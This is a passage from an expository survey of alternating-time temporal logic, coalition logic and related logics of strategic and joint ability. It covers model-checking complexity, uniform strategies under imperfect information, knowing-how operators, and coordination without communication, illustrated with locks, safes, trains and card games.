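⟨C⟩Xφ is the one-step guarantee written ⟨C⟩φ in coalition logic. ⟨C⟩Fφ, short for ⟨C⟩⊤Uφ, means that C can reach a state where φ is true. "Until" is stricter here than in ordinary speech, because φUψ is false if ψ never happens. If the police might never come, the passengers can't guarantee to hold the bully until the police arrive, even if they could hold him indefinitely.

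Alur and colleagues illustrate the logic with a train at a railway crossing and a controller who operates the gate.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| outside | train | outside (stay), requested (ask to enter) |
| requested | controller | granted, outside (refuse), requested (delay) |
| granted | train | inside (enter), outside (give up the permission) |
| inside | controller | inside (keep the gate closed), outside (reopen it) |

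For simplicity, only one agent in this example has a real choice at each state. The method below also works when all agents choose at once.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

Can the controller keep the train out of the crossing forever? To find out, we look for the states from which a coalition can stay safe:

1. Start with the set of all safe states, which here are "outside", "requested" and "granted".
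2. Delete every state where the coalition has no joint action that guarantees that the next state is still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller set, and stop when a round deletes nothing.

In the first round, "outside" stays in the set because both of the train's options lead to safe states. "Requested" stays too, because the controller can refuse. We delete "granted" because the train can enter from there and the controller can't stop it. In the second round we delete nothing, so we stop. From either remaining state, the controller can therefore keep the train out by never granting a request, but it loses this power once it grants one.

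Repetition matters more if we ask from which states the train is *bound* to stay out, whatever anybody does, which is to ask what the empty coalition can guarantee. The first round again deletes "granted". The second deletes "requested", because the controller might grant the request, and the third deletes "outside", because the train might ask. So even from "outside", the train is not bound to stay out, although nothing unsafe can happen within two steps.

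| Coalition | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | outside, requested, granted | – | – |
| controller | outside, requested | outside, requested | – |
| empty coalition | outside, requested | outside | no states |

The train can stay out from all three safe states, since it can always give up its permission.

The method relies on a law of ATL:

⟨C⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨C⟩X⟨C⟩Gφ

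A coalition can keep φ true forever if and only if φ is true now and the coalition can force a next state from which it can still keep φ true forever. To find the states where this holds, we can start with the states where φ is true and repeatedly delete those where the others can respond to each of the coalition's actions in a way that leads out of the remaining set. The procedure must stop, because each round except the last deletes at least one of a finite number of states. At every state that survives, the coalition has an action that leads only to surviving states, so it can keep φ true forever by always choosing such an action.

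To find out whether a coalition can *reach* a goal, we start with the goal states and keep adding states from which the coalition can force the next state into the set. To check whether the train alone can get inside, we start with "inside" and add "granted". We can't add "requested", because the controller may refuse, or "outside", because the train can only stay there or request entry. For "φ until ψ", we start with the states where ψ is true and add only states where φ is true.

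The train can thus guarantee entry only from "granted" and "inside", and the controller can keep it out from the other two states. Games in which agents take turns are always determined in this way, meaning that from every state either one side can guarantee its goal or the other can prevent it. The matching-dial lock is not determined, even if Dora and Emil can reset their dials every minute. Dora has no strategy that guarantees the lock will ever open, and Emil has none that guarantees it will stay shut.

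### How much of this can a computer check?

Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the system multiplied by the length of the formula. The railway crossing has only nine transitions, so checking it is quick. But the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of a system's description. A device with 30 on/off switches can have more than a billion states, and ten agents with two actions each produce 1,024 combinations of actions in each state. Alur and colleagues point out that even a single step of the calculation can become very hard if we work directly from the short description to avoid listing every state and transition.

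ATL also restricts what we can say, because each temporal operator must come directly after a coalition. A more expressive logic, ATL∗, removes this restriction. In ATL∗ we can say, for example, that an agent has a strategy to ensure that either only finitely many requests occur or infinitely many grants do. Checking ATL∗ formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. If we limit the length, the time is again polynomial in the size of the system.

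Before trying to build a system, a designer may also want to know whether *any* system could meet a list of requirements. This is the satisfiability problem. In *Alternating-time temporal logic with explicit strategies*, Walther, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) report that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for ATL, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the requirements. They prove that adding names for particular strategies makes the problem no harder. For ATL∗, *Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* gives the same complexity for both problems.

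| Logic | Does this system satisfy the formula? | Could any system satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| coalition logic | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL∗ | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

These are worst cases, and tools often do better in practice. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL∗AS*, built the first tool specifically for ATL∗ and tested it on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. One version, which lists states individually, needed more than 27 hours for a model with nearly 500,000 states. Another, which stores sets of states as compact diagrams, handled over three million states in less than an hour and a half.

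Both figures are for systems whose runs eventually end, which are much easier to check than systems that run forever. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their tool for systems that run forever with an older one designed for a more general logic. Both tools had to decide whether each of several processes waiting for a shared resource can ensure that its wait ends. With six processes and only 257 states, the new tool took 21 seconds and the older one took almost 17 hours.

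Long formulas were hard to check even in small models, as the theory predicts. In a model with about a thousand states, the tool could check whether two agents can reach 18 goals in succession, but with 19 it ran out of resources. Other developers have aimed to support many logics in one tool. VITAMIN supports 12, according to *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025).

One reason for having so many logics is that "C has a strategy that works whatever the others do" leaves several things open.

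### Can the coalition change its plans?

Claims about ability can contain other claims about ability. Suppose that the train is outside, and we ask whether it can ensure that it never requests entry but is always able to do so at the next step:

⟨train⟩G(¬requested ∧ ⟨train⟩X requested)

This formula is true in ATL. The train can stay outside forever, and when we evaluate the inner claim, we no longer assume that it sticks to this strategy. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2007), in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, call such strategies *revocable* and study the alternative, in which agents must keep to their chosen strategy. The formula is then false, because a train committed to staying outside can't request entry.

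Someone who wants to keep an option open needs the revocable reading. The irrevocable reading is more accurate if the strategy is a program that nobody can change after installation.

When strategies are irrevocable, what agents can achieve also depends on whether they can remember the past. Suppose the goal is for the train to stay outside for one step and then request entry. If its strategy depends only on the current state, a train that stays outside once must stay outside every time. With memory, it can commit to staying outside the first time and requesting entry the second.

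Other logics let us choose which commitments to hold fixed. In ATL with *strategy contexts*, a coalition can replace its own earlier strategies while agents outside it keep theirs (*On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts*, 2025). If the controller has adopted the strategy of granting every request, the train can guarantee that it gets inside, which it can't do otherwise. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge's *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (2005) instead adds an operator that means "if this agent were committed to this strategy, φ would be true". *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) points out that these commitments are irrevocable, because the operator removes the agent's other options from the model.

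### Does it need memory, and what can it afford?

In ATL itself, agents don't need memory. If a coalition can keep a system safe or reach a goal, it can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state. The controller, for instance, can refuse every request without keeping a record of earlier ones.

This changes when goals become more complex. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two warehouse robots carry pallets that neither can move alone. At a staging point, each robot chooses the left or right loading bay. If they choose the same bay and the aisle is clear, they deliver from it and return to the staging point. If they choose different bays, or other traffic blocks the aisle, they go to a recovery area, where the aisle is sure to be clear for the next attempt. Their goal is to serve both bays again and again.

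No strategy without memory achieves this. If the robots always choose the left bay at the staging point, the traffic can keep the aisle clear, and they will never serve the right bay. If they always choose different bays there, they always end up in the recovery area, where their fixed choices complete at most one of the two kinds of delivery. But they need to remember only which bay they served last.

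Najib also gives each bay a score. A delivery adds 4 to the score of its bay, and a visit to the recovery area takes 1 from both. Suppose the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can. Robots that alternate between the bays then repeat a cycle of six steps: staging, recovery, left, staging, recovery, right. Each bay gains 4 − 2 = 2 per cycle, or 1/3 per step. The robots can't guarantee both bays an average above 1/3. Every delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the combined score, so the combined average is at most 2/3.

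A coalition may have one strategy that achieves a goal, such as serving both bays, and another that achieves a certain average score, but no single strategy that does both. This is the long-run version of Ada and Ben's two guarantees, which they can't use together. Najib also proves that, when such averages matter, strategies with unlimited memory can sometimes guarantee more than any finite-memory strategy. The difference is small, since finite memory is enough to guarantee any average strictly below the best that unlimited memory can approach.

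A strategy may not help agents who can't follow it. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) describes a tool for a version of ATL that accounts for agents' bounded rationality by counting only sufficiently simple strategies.

Agents can also run out of money, fuel or time. Resource-bounded versions of ATL express what a coalition can achieve with a given budget. Suppose the controller uses one unit to refuse or delay a request and none to grant it. With ten units, the controller can turn the train away ten times. But no finite budget lets it keep the train out forever, because the train can always request entry again.

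Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli use their tool to calculate such a budget. In their model, two automated defenders with a shared budget protect five servers from an attacker over ten time steps. The defenders see only some of the attacker's actions, so they can respond only when the evidence of an attack is strong enough. The smallest budget that let them guarantee that no server remained compromised was 10 under one rule for judging evidence, 12 under another, and 14 under two others.

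### What will everyone else do?

In ATL, a strategy must succeed even if all the other agents work together to defeat the coalition. This is the right test for a safety guarantee, but it often makes agents seem less able than they are. For example, the train can't guarantee that it will ever get through the crossing, because the controller could refuse every request.

One remedy is to assume that the controller is fair. Alur and colleagues distinguish two versions of this assumption. In the stronger version, a controller that repeatedly has the chance to grant a request must sometimes grant it, so the train can get in by asking repeatedly. In the weaker version, the controller has to grant a request only if it has the chance to do so continuously. This doesn't help the train, because each refusal sends it back outside, where there is no request to grant.

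Sometimes it makes more sense to judge a strategy by its probability of success. If Dora tosses a coin to set her dial each minute, and Emil can't see the result before he chooses, their dials match with probability 1/2 whatever he does. The probability that the lock opens at least once in *n* minutes is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is more than 99.9 per cent after ten minutes. So Dora has an excellent strategy for opening the lock, even though a run in which it never opens is still possible.

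Probabilistic versions of ATL can express this, because their formulas can state that a coalition can achieve its goal with at least a given probability. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies one of these logics to rockets. A drawback is that separate abilities may no longer combine, as we saw with Ada's and Ben's stiff keys.

Most people, however, have goals of their own, rather than acting at random or trying to thwart others. Goranko and Ju (2022) developed a logic of *conditional* ability for such cases. In their example, Alice is coming to campus and Bob wants to meet her there. He can't guarantee that they will meet regardless of what she does. But if she has to return a book and only the library accepts it, Bob can meet her by going to the library, provided that she acts on her goal. If there is also a return box by the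 gym, he has a good response to each of her choices but no single plan that works for both, so he needs to find out where she is going.

A coalition may also care whether others can still get what they want. In 2018, Valentin Goranko and Sebastian Enqvist proposed a "socially friendly" coalition logic, which can express that a coalition is able to secure its own goal in a way that leaves the others able to achieve theirs. Suppose the road crew can shut the land gate by hand or with the tractor, and the harbour staff need the tractor for the sea gate. Both methods achieve the road crew's goal, but only shutting the gate by hand is socially friendly.

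*Strategy logic* is more general than ATL. In ATL, "some strategy of the coalition" always comes before "every strategy of the others". Strategy logic lets us combine "some" and "every" in any order, give the same strategy to several agents, and say that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only their own. But checking formulas of full strategy logic is non-elementary, which means that no fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) bounds the time it can take.

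Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, keep much of this flexibility but look only one step ahead. In their notation, ((x, y))φ means that φ is true after the first agent does x and the second does y. With Dora first and Emil second, we can write:

- ∃x∀y((x, y))open, which means that Dora can guarantee that the lock opens. This is false.
- ∀y∃x((x, y))open, which means that she can open it if she sees Emil's setting first. This is true.
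- ∃x((x, x))open, which means that the lock opens if they both choose a certain setting. This is true of the matching-dial lock and false of the similar-looking model that opens only when the settings differ.

Coalition logic can't distinguish those two locks because they have the same effectivity function. The new logic can also express conditional and socially friendly abilities and one-step Nash equilibria. Checking whether one of its formulas holds in a given model is PSPACE-complete, much easier than for full strategy logic.

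Catta and colleagues also give a complete set of axioms, the first for any variant of strategy logic. By working through all the proofs, a computer can eventually confirm any formula that is true in every model. But satisfiability is undecidable, so no program can always determine when a formula isn't true in every model. Researchers had assumed that full strategy logic has no complete set of axioms that a computer could list, but Catta and colleagues argue that this question is open again.

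## Must the group know how to do it?

A gang of robbers stands in front of a safe, and none of them knows the code. Like Maisy, the gang has a guarantee, since some sequence of keys opens the safe, but most people would hesitate to say that the gang can open it. ATL has the same problem, where we assume that agents can see which state they are in.

### Strategies that nobody can follow

*Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) reduces the problem to one robber and a one-digit code. A banker sets the code to 0 or 1 and leaves. The robber then has to type a digit without having seen the code.

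| Robber | The code is 0 | The code is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| types 0 | the safe opens | the vault door traps him |
| types 1 | the vault door traps him | the safe opens |

The states "the code is 0" and "the code is 1" are *indistinguishable* for the robber, because in either one, he can't rule out the other. Logicians represent imperfect information by specifying which states each agent can't distinguish. They also assume that an agent has the same actions available in indistinguishable states, since agents know their own options.

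In ATL, even before the banker has set the code, the robber can guarantee that the safe will open. His strategy is to wait, then type 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if it is 1. But he can't follow this strategy, because it requires different actions in states that look the same to him. A strategy is *uniform* if it prescribes the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart, and a joint strategy is uniform if every member's strategy is uniform. When the robber has to type, his only uniform strategies are "type 0" and "type 1", and each fails for one of the codes. So if we count only uniform strategies, he cannot guarantee that the safe will open.

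### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

Uniformity alone does not solve the problem. Suppose the banker has now set the code to 0. "Type 0" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe from this state. If the banker had chosen 1, "type 1" would have opened it. So the robber had no winning strategy before the banker set the code, but he has one afterwards and knows that one exists, even though he has learned nothing about the code.

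We therefore need to separate three claims. In the table, K(C) means "C knows that" and H(C) means "C knows how to bring it about that".

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| C has a winning strategy | ⟨C⟩φ |
| C knows that it has a winning strategy | K(C)⟨C⟩φ |
| C has a strategy that it knows to be winning | H(C)φ |

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, illustrate the difference with a traveller at a fork in the road. She knows that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She has a winning strategy and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know how to reach prosperity.

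In another of their examples, an agent has a winning strategy without knowing it. Two travellers vote on which road to take, and they go left unless both vote to go right. If prosperity lies to the left, either traveller can guarantee reaching it by voting left. But a traveller who can't tell which road leads to prosperity doesn't know that she has a winning strategy, because if prosperity lay to the right, she would need the other's vote.

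The implications always hold in the other direction. If C knows how to bring about φ, then one strategy works in every state that C can't rule out. So C has a winning strategy in each of those states, and therefore knows that it has one. The actual state is among them, so C does have one.

Philosophers call the knowledge in the second claim *de dicto* and the knowledge in the third *de re*. As Broersen and colleagues explain, the difference is again in the order of "some" and "every". In the second claim, for *every* state that C can't rule out, *some* strategy leads to φ, whereas in the third, *some* strategy leads to φ from *every* such state. ATEL, the first logic to add knowledge to ATL, cannot express this difference.

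The third claim is close to what Schwarz calls transparent ability. It is the natural one to use if we are asking what someone can set out to do. (Whether ignorance also excuses people who failed to act is a question about blame.)

### What it means for a group to know

For a single agent, a strategy has to work in all the states that look the same to that agent. For a group, there are three standard ways to decide which states to consider:

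- With *distributed* or pooled knowledge, we consider only the states that no member can rule out. This is what the members would know if they shared all their information.
- If *every member* has to know, we consider every state that at least one member can't rule out.
- With *common knowledge*, everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. We then also have to consider the states that a member could not rule out if one of those states were actual, and continue in this way until we find no new ones.

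Each definition includes all the states of the one before it, so a single strategy that works in all of them is harder to find.

Suppose a safe has the code 4816. Fay knows the first two digits, Gus knows the last two, and both know who knows what. Only Gus can reach the keypad, and he has one attempt.

| Who has to identify the strategy | Possible codes | One strategy for Gus that works for all of them |
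|---|---|---|
| Fay and Gus, pooling what they know | 1 | type 4816 |
| Fay alone | 100 | type 48 and then the two digits he knows |
| Gus alone | 100 | none |
| both Fay and Gus, separately | 199 | none |
| Fay and Gus, with common knowledge | 10,000 | none |

A hundred codes begin with 48 and a hundred end with 16. Since 4816 is on both lists, the total is 199. For common knowledge, all the other codes count too. For example, Fay can't rule out 4807, and if that were the code, Gus couldn't rule out 5507.

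Fay can identify a strategy for Gus without knowing the whole code. Jamroga and Ågotnes compare an agent in her position to a "boss" who points out the right strategy to the team.

Now suppose that the safe has two keypads, with Fay at the one for the first half of the code and Gus at the other. The strategy "each types the digits they know" works for all 10,000 codes, and it is uniform because each person's part depends only on what that person knows. Fay and Gus therefore know how to open the safe in every sense in the table, although neither knows the code and neither has to tell the other anything. (Dora and Emil also know how to open their lock, but they have to choose between two working strategies.)

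The kind of knowledge a group needs depends largely on whether its members can talk. Jamroga and Ågotnes suggest that pooled knowledge is appropriate for robbers who can discuss their plans first, and something like common knowledge for robbers who must coordinate as they act. Naumov and Tao note that if the members of a political faction meet and share everything they know, their pooled knowledge becomes common knowledge, so the distinction no longer matters.

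If the members of a group can't talk, it may not be enough for each of them to know the right strategy. In another example from Jamroga and Ågotnes, two robots play as a team with an ace, a king and a queen. Each robot gets one card and sees only its own. The first can keep its card or exchange it for the remaining one. At the same time, the second can keep the usual ranking or change it so that the queen beats the ace. They win if the first robot ends up with the better card.

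Suppose the first robot has the ace and the second has the queen. Each can work out that they will win if the first keeps its card and the second leaves the ranking alone. But they don't have common knowledge of this. The first robot can't rule out that the second has the king. If the second had the king, it couldn't rule out that the first has the queen. And a first robot with the queen would have no safe choice, because it needs to exchange the queen if the second has the king and keep it if the second has the ace.

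Requiring every member to know has the odd consequence that a group can lose know-how by gaining a member. Suppose Fay knows how to open a box, but Gus thinks its lock may be jammed. Then Fay by herself knows how to open it, but Fay and Gus as a group do not, even though Gus does nothing to stop her. This can't happen if the group's members pool their knowledge.

The people who identify a strategy may also be different from the people who carry it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that can't tell whether the market is bad, good for small firms, or an oligopoly. It should wait in a bad market, produce on its own in a market that is good for small firms, and work as a subcontractor in an oligopoly. One consultant can recognise only an oligopoly, and another only a bad market. When the market is good for small firms, neither consultant alone can identify the right strategy, but together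 they can, because one rules out an oligopoly and the other rules out a bad market.

In a bad market, even the two consultants can't give the company a complete strategy if it has no memory. It would have to wait now and start production later, but the two situations look the same to it. But the consultants can advise it to wait and then consult them again.

A group may be unable to pool its members' information. Ågotnes and Alechina (2018), in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge*, express the ability to pool information as the condition that if C has distributed knowledge of φ, then C can ensure that every member knows φ. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study an extreme case in which one agent can act but has no information about the state, while the other sees the state but can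 neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. They show that the two can never attain common knowledge of the state.

### Two logics of knowing how

Ordinary knowledge operators evaluate a statement in one state at a time, so they can't express whether the *same* strategy works in all of them. Jamroga and Ågotnes solve this by evaluating statements in a set of states at once. An agent has *constructive knowledge* that she can achieve φ if a single uniform strategy achieves φ from every state she can't rule out. The name comes from constructive mathematics, where one has to find an object to prove that it exists.

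A characteristic law of constructive knowledge, written 𝒦, is

𝒦(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ (𝒦φ ∨ 𝒦ψ).

Ordinary knowledge doesn't obey this law. Take Kenny's pack of cards, lying face down on a table. You know that either you can draw a red card from the top or you can draw a black one, since the top card is red or black. But you don't know this constructively, because you would have to know how to draw a red card or know how to draw a black one, and you know neither.

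By a similar law for "not", an agent has constructive knowledge of not-φ whenever she lacks constructive knowledge of φ. Someone who can't tell whether it is raining would then constructively "know" that it isn't, even when it is. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that we can leave out formulas where "not" directly follows the constructive knowledge operator without reducing what the language can express. In the restricted language, whatever an agent constructively knows is true.

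Naumov and Tao instead introduce a separate operator for know-how, based on the group's pooled knowledge. H(C)φ is true if C has a single joint action that leads to φ at the next step, whatever the others do, from every state that no member of C can rule out.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo choose a road by majority vote, and the right-hand road is the good one. Any two of them can force either direction. If Ada and Ben can't tell which road is good, even by pooling what they know, they have a winning strategy and know they have one, but they don't know how to win. Ben and Cleo have the same power, and if they can tell which road is good, they also know how to win.

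Know-how obeys its own version of superadditivity. If C and D have no common members, then

(H(C)φ ∧ H(D)ψ) → H(C ∪ D)(φ ∧ ψ).

If nobody in C ∪ D can rule out a state, then nobody in C can, and nobody in D can. So in that state, C's part of the joint action ensures φ, and D's part ensures ψ. The law depends on the members pooling their knowledge, because if each had to know separately, Gus's doubts about the jammed lock could again be an obstacle.

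Naumov and Tao also assume that agents remember only what they can tell from the current state. Suppose a traveller can choose between two identical-looking forks, and knows that the good road is on the left at the first and on the right at the second. If she remembered her choice, she would know which road to take when she arrived. If she doesn't, she knows how to reach a fork where she will have a winning strategy, but not one where she will know what that strategy is.

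*Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends distributed know-how to multi-step strategies. It also assumes that a group can achieve more than its individual members can jointly do, because subgroups have collective actions of their own.

### How much harder is it to check?

The method of deleting states relies on the ATL law

⟨C⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨C⟩X⟨C⟩Gφ.

Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that this law fails for uniform strategies, and the robber's case is a counterexample. The right side is true because the robber is not trapped before the banker sets the code, and whichever code the banker chooses, the robber will then have a uniform strategy that keeps him from being trapped. The left side is false because no single uniform strategy works for both codes.

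We therefore can't choose an action for one state without also choosing it for every state that looks the same. A program may have to search through whole strategies, and an agent with two actions in each of 20 distinguishable situations has more than a million of them. Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time under full information, but it is Δ₂ᵖ-complete when strategies must be uniform and depend only on the current state. It is then among the hardest problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could instantly get answers to questions in NP. Adding constructive knowledge to the language doesn't make the problem harder.

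If agents remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable. Alur and colleagues had announced this based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape, they construct a finite three-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 can keep a certain condition true forever if and only if the machine never halts. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it halts, so none can determine for every such game whether the two agents have a winning strategy.

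The proof uses the agents' ignorance to carry information. Roughly, the possible histories of the game represent the cells of the machine's tape and the gaps between them. Neighbouring histories look the same to agent 1 or to agent 2, in alternation. At the cell the machine is working on, an agent has to make the move that matches the machine's next step, or the condition fails. Uniformity then requires that agent to make the same move in the neighbouring history. The other agent can't tell that history from the next one along, so the information passes from cell to cell.

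The strategies in this proof are computable, and Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from what the agents cannot see. Their construction also works if the coalition must know which strategy is winning.

Some special cases are decidable. In *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove decidability for games with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) follows another approach, in which strategies depend only on the current state and the state includes whatever the agents remember. In a finite model, this limits the agents to finite memory.

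### Who knows whose strategy?

Members of a group may also need to know what the others are going to do. Most logics assume either that agents don't know one another's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) allows for cases in between. In its models, we can specify that Ben knows Ada's strategy, and separately whether Ada knows that he does.

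They illustrate the difference with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, and can give one another only limited hints. Suppose it is Ada's turn, then Ben's, then Cleo's. Ada sees that Ben has a 1 and Cleo has a 2. She could tell Ben about his 1, and he would play it. But it is better to tell Cleo about her 2. If Ben infers that he must have a 1, he plays it, and Cleo can then play her 2. Ada's one hint has then led to two plays, a tactic players call a *finesse*.

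In Sierra Miranda and Studer's simplified model, Ada's strategy is to give Cleo the hint if Ben has a 1, and otherwise to tell Ben that he doesn't have one. If Ben knows this strategy, he can infer from the hint to Cleo that he has a 1. If he doesn't know it, he learns nothing about his own cards from the hint.

Ada also needs to know that Ben knows her strategy. If he knows it but she isn't sure that he does, he will still draw the right conclusion, but she can't count on that when she chooses her hint.

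For some tasks, no finite number of such levels is enough. Suppose two agents start with the values 0 and 1 and have to settle on one of them so that the choice is common knowledge. After they have reliably told each other their values, one agent chooses the smaller value but doesn't announce it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if that agent's strategy is too.

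Agents in this logic remember everything they observe, but checking a formula is still decidable if the formula doesn't mention common knowledge. The strategies are given in advance, so there is no need to search for one, and each formula looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Whether checking is also decidable for formulas that mention common knowledge is an open question.

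## Can the members coordinate, and will they?

Fay and Gus can open the two-keypad safe without communicating, because each has only one sensible thing to type. Dora and Emil are in separate rooms and have two good plans for opening their lock, but no way to agree on one.

Coalition logic overlooks this problem because ⟨C⟩φ requires only that a suitable joint action exists. Recent systems, including the one in *Value Coalition Logic* (Wang 2026), keep that condition. Hawke argues in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* (2017) that the logic therefore assumes that the members of a coalition can communicate. In one of Hawke's examples, two generals are camped separately above an enemy fortress. They will win if they attack at the same time and lose otherwise, but they can't exchange messages and haven't agreed on a time. Any time would work, so they have many winning plans.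 They might win by luck, but they can't ensure it because they have no way to settle on the same plan.

Hawke calls a game *vocal* if the players can communicate at will and *tacit* if the members of a coalition can't communicate reliably. Hawke takes ⟨C⟩φ to be the right notion of ability only for vocal games. Saying that the generals have the ability to win but can't use it makes little difference for Hawke, because it seems to amount to saying that they can't guarantee victory.

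### Discarding the worse strategies

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, build coordination into the definition of joint ability. Their agents narrow down their strategies as follows:

1. Each agent starts with every strategy they could actually follow, which means every uniform strategy.
2. Each agent discards a strategy if they believe that another of their strategies works whenever it does, and don't believe the reverse. In making this comparison, they consider only the strategies that they believe the others have kept.
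3. The agents repeat step 2 for as many rounds as it takes.
4. They are jointly able to achieve the goal if and only if *every* combination of the remaining strategies achieves it.

Agents outside the coalition keep all their strategies, so the coalition still has to succeed whatever they do.

Ada and Ben pass this test. If Ada turns her key, the lock opens as long as Ben or Cleo turns theirs, but if she waits, it opens only if both of them do. Ada therefore rules out waiting, and so does Ben. The only combination left is for both to turn their keys, which opens the lock whatever Cleo does.

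Dora and Emil fail this test. The lock opens only if both choose left or both choose right, so neither setting is better for either of them. They discard neither, and two of the four remaining combinations leave the lock shut.

Game theorists call a similar procedure the iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. They usually assume a complete description of the game, including what every player believes. Ghaderi and colleagues often don't need one. Suppose one agent has to perform a certain action and the other must not. The two are jointly able to do this whatever they believe about the rest of the world, even if their beliefs contradict each other.

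### When an easier goal is harder to achieve

In the examples that Ghaderi and colleagues use to test their definition, an agent P acts first, and an agent Q sees what P did and then acts. Each chooses whether to perform a certain action, and success depends on both choices and on some fact. Suppose the action is raising a hand and the fact is how a coin landed. Q hasn't seen the coin but knows that P has.

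| | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They succeed on heads if** | P raises a hand and Q doesn't | Q doesn't raise a hand | Q doesn't raise a hand |
| **They succeed on tails if** | Q raises a hand and P doesn't | Q raises a hand | Q raises a hand, or neither does |
| **Are they jointly able?** | yes | no | yes |

In Example 2, P has to raise a hand on heads and keep it down on tails. Q knows this, so Q can use P's action as a signal and do the opposite, even though nobody arranged a signal.

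Here it matters that Q *knows* that P has seen the coin, because a true belief that P knows the result may not be enough. Suppose Q wrongly believes that the coin landed tails and that P knows it did. Q is right that P knows how the coin landed, but expects P's hand to stay down. If P raises it, Q's reasoning does not determine how to respond.

The goal in Example 3 is easier because P may now do anything, so every way of succeeding in Example 2 still works. But there is now a second code. P could raise a hand for heads and Q could do the opposite of P, or P could raise a hand for tails and Q could copy P. When Q sees P's hand go up, Q can't tell which code P is using. Either code would work if both agents used it, but neither agent has a reason to discard either one.

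In Example 4 the goal is easier still, and P and Q are again able to achieve it. On tails, P can ensure success by keeping the hand down, whatever Q does, so P won't raise it. A raised hand therefore means heads, and Q should respond by doing nothing. If P's hand stays down, Q should also do nothing, because doing nothing is required on heads and harmless on tails.

Monotonicity, the law that a coalition able to ensure something can also ensure anything that follows from it, therefore fails on this account. (Ghaderi and colleagues cite Examples 3 and 4 for this, but by their own definitions the relevant pair is Examples 2 and 3.) Monotonicity holds for guarantees because a joint action that ensures the harder goal also ensures the easier one. Joint ability, however, requires every remaining combination of strategies to achieve the goal. More combinations achieve an easier goal, but the agents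 may also have less reason to discard strategies, so more combinations can remain and some of them may fail.

*A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities under Strategy Commitments* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler case, which we can describe with dials. If a lock opens only when both dials point right, Dora and Emil will both choose right. If an engineer then makes the lock easier to open, by letting it also open when both dials point left, it becomes the matching-dial lock, and Dora and Emil lose their joint ability to open it.

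Superadditivity fails too, as Hawke shows with a logic for two players who rule out only actions that are bound to fail. By choosing right, Dora can prevent the mismatch with her dial on left and Emil's on right, and Emil can prevent the opposite mismatch by choosing right too. If they prevent both mismatches, the lock opens. But without communication, they can't count on doing so, because Dora could also choose left, which would rule out the same mismatch that Emil can prevent, and she doesn't know which one he will rule out.

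Pauly's axioms remain correct for guarantees, but these results show that the axioms don't apply to what people can achieve when they haven't first agreed on a plan.

### How extra knowledge can get in the way

The coin examples include no actions for gathering information. In a later paper, *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing* (2009), Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance add such actions. Their example is a safe with two locks, each with two buttons. The safe opens when the correct button on the first lock is pressed and then the correct button on the second. Any other sequence of presses sets off an alarm. P and Q take turns, starting with P, and must open the safe in exactly four steps. An agent can use a turn to read a lock's combination instead of pressing a button.

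Suppose first that P can read and operate only the first lock, and Q only the second. They are then jointly able to open the safe. P reads, Q reads, P presses and Q presses. This holds whatever they know at the start, and even if neither can see what the other does. If P doesn't know the first combination and the device for reading it is broken, they are not jointly able to open the safe, even if Q knows both combinations.

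Now let both agents operate both locks, again without seeing each other's actions. Suppose it is common knowledge that Q knows both combinations and P knows neither. This looks like an improvement, since Q could open the safe alone if P did nothing but read. But they could also divide the work as before, and they don't know which plan the other is following:

| | Q operates only the second lock | Q operates both locks |
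|---|---|---|
| **P operates the first lock** | the safe opens | failure |
| **P only reads** | failure | the safe opens |

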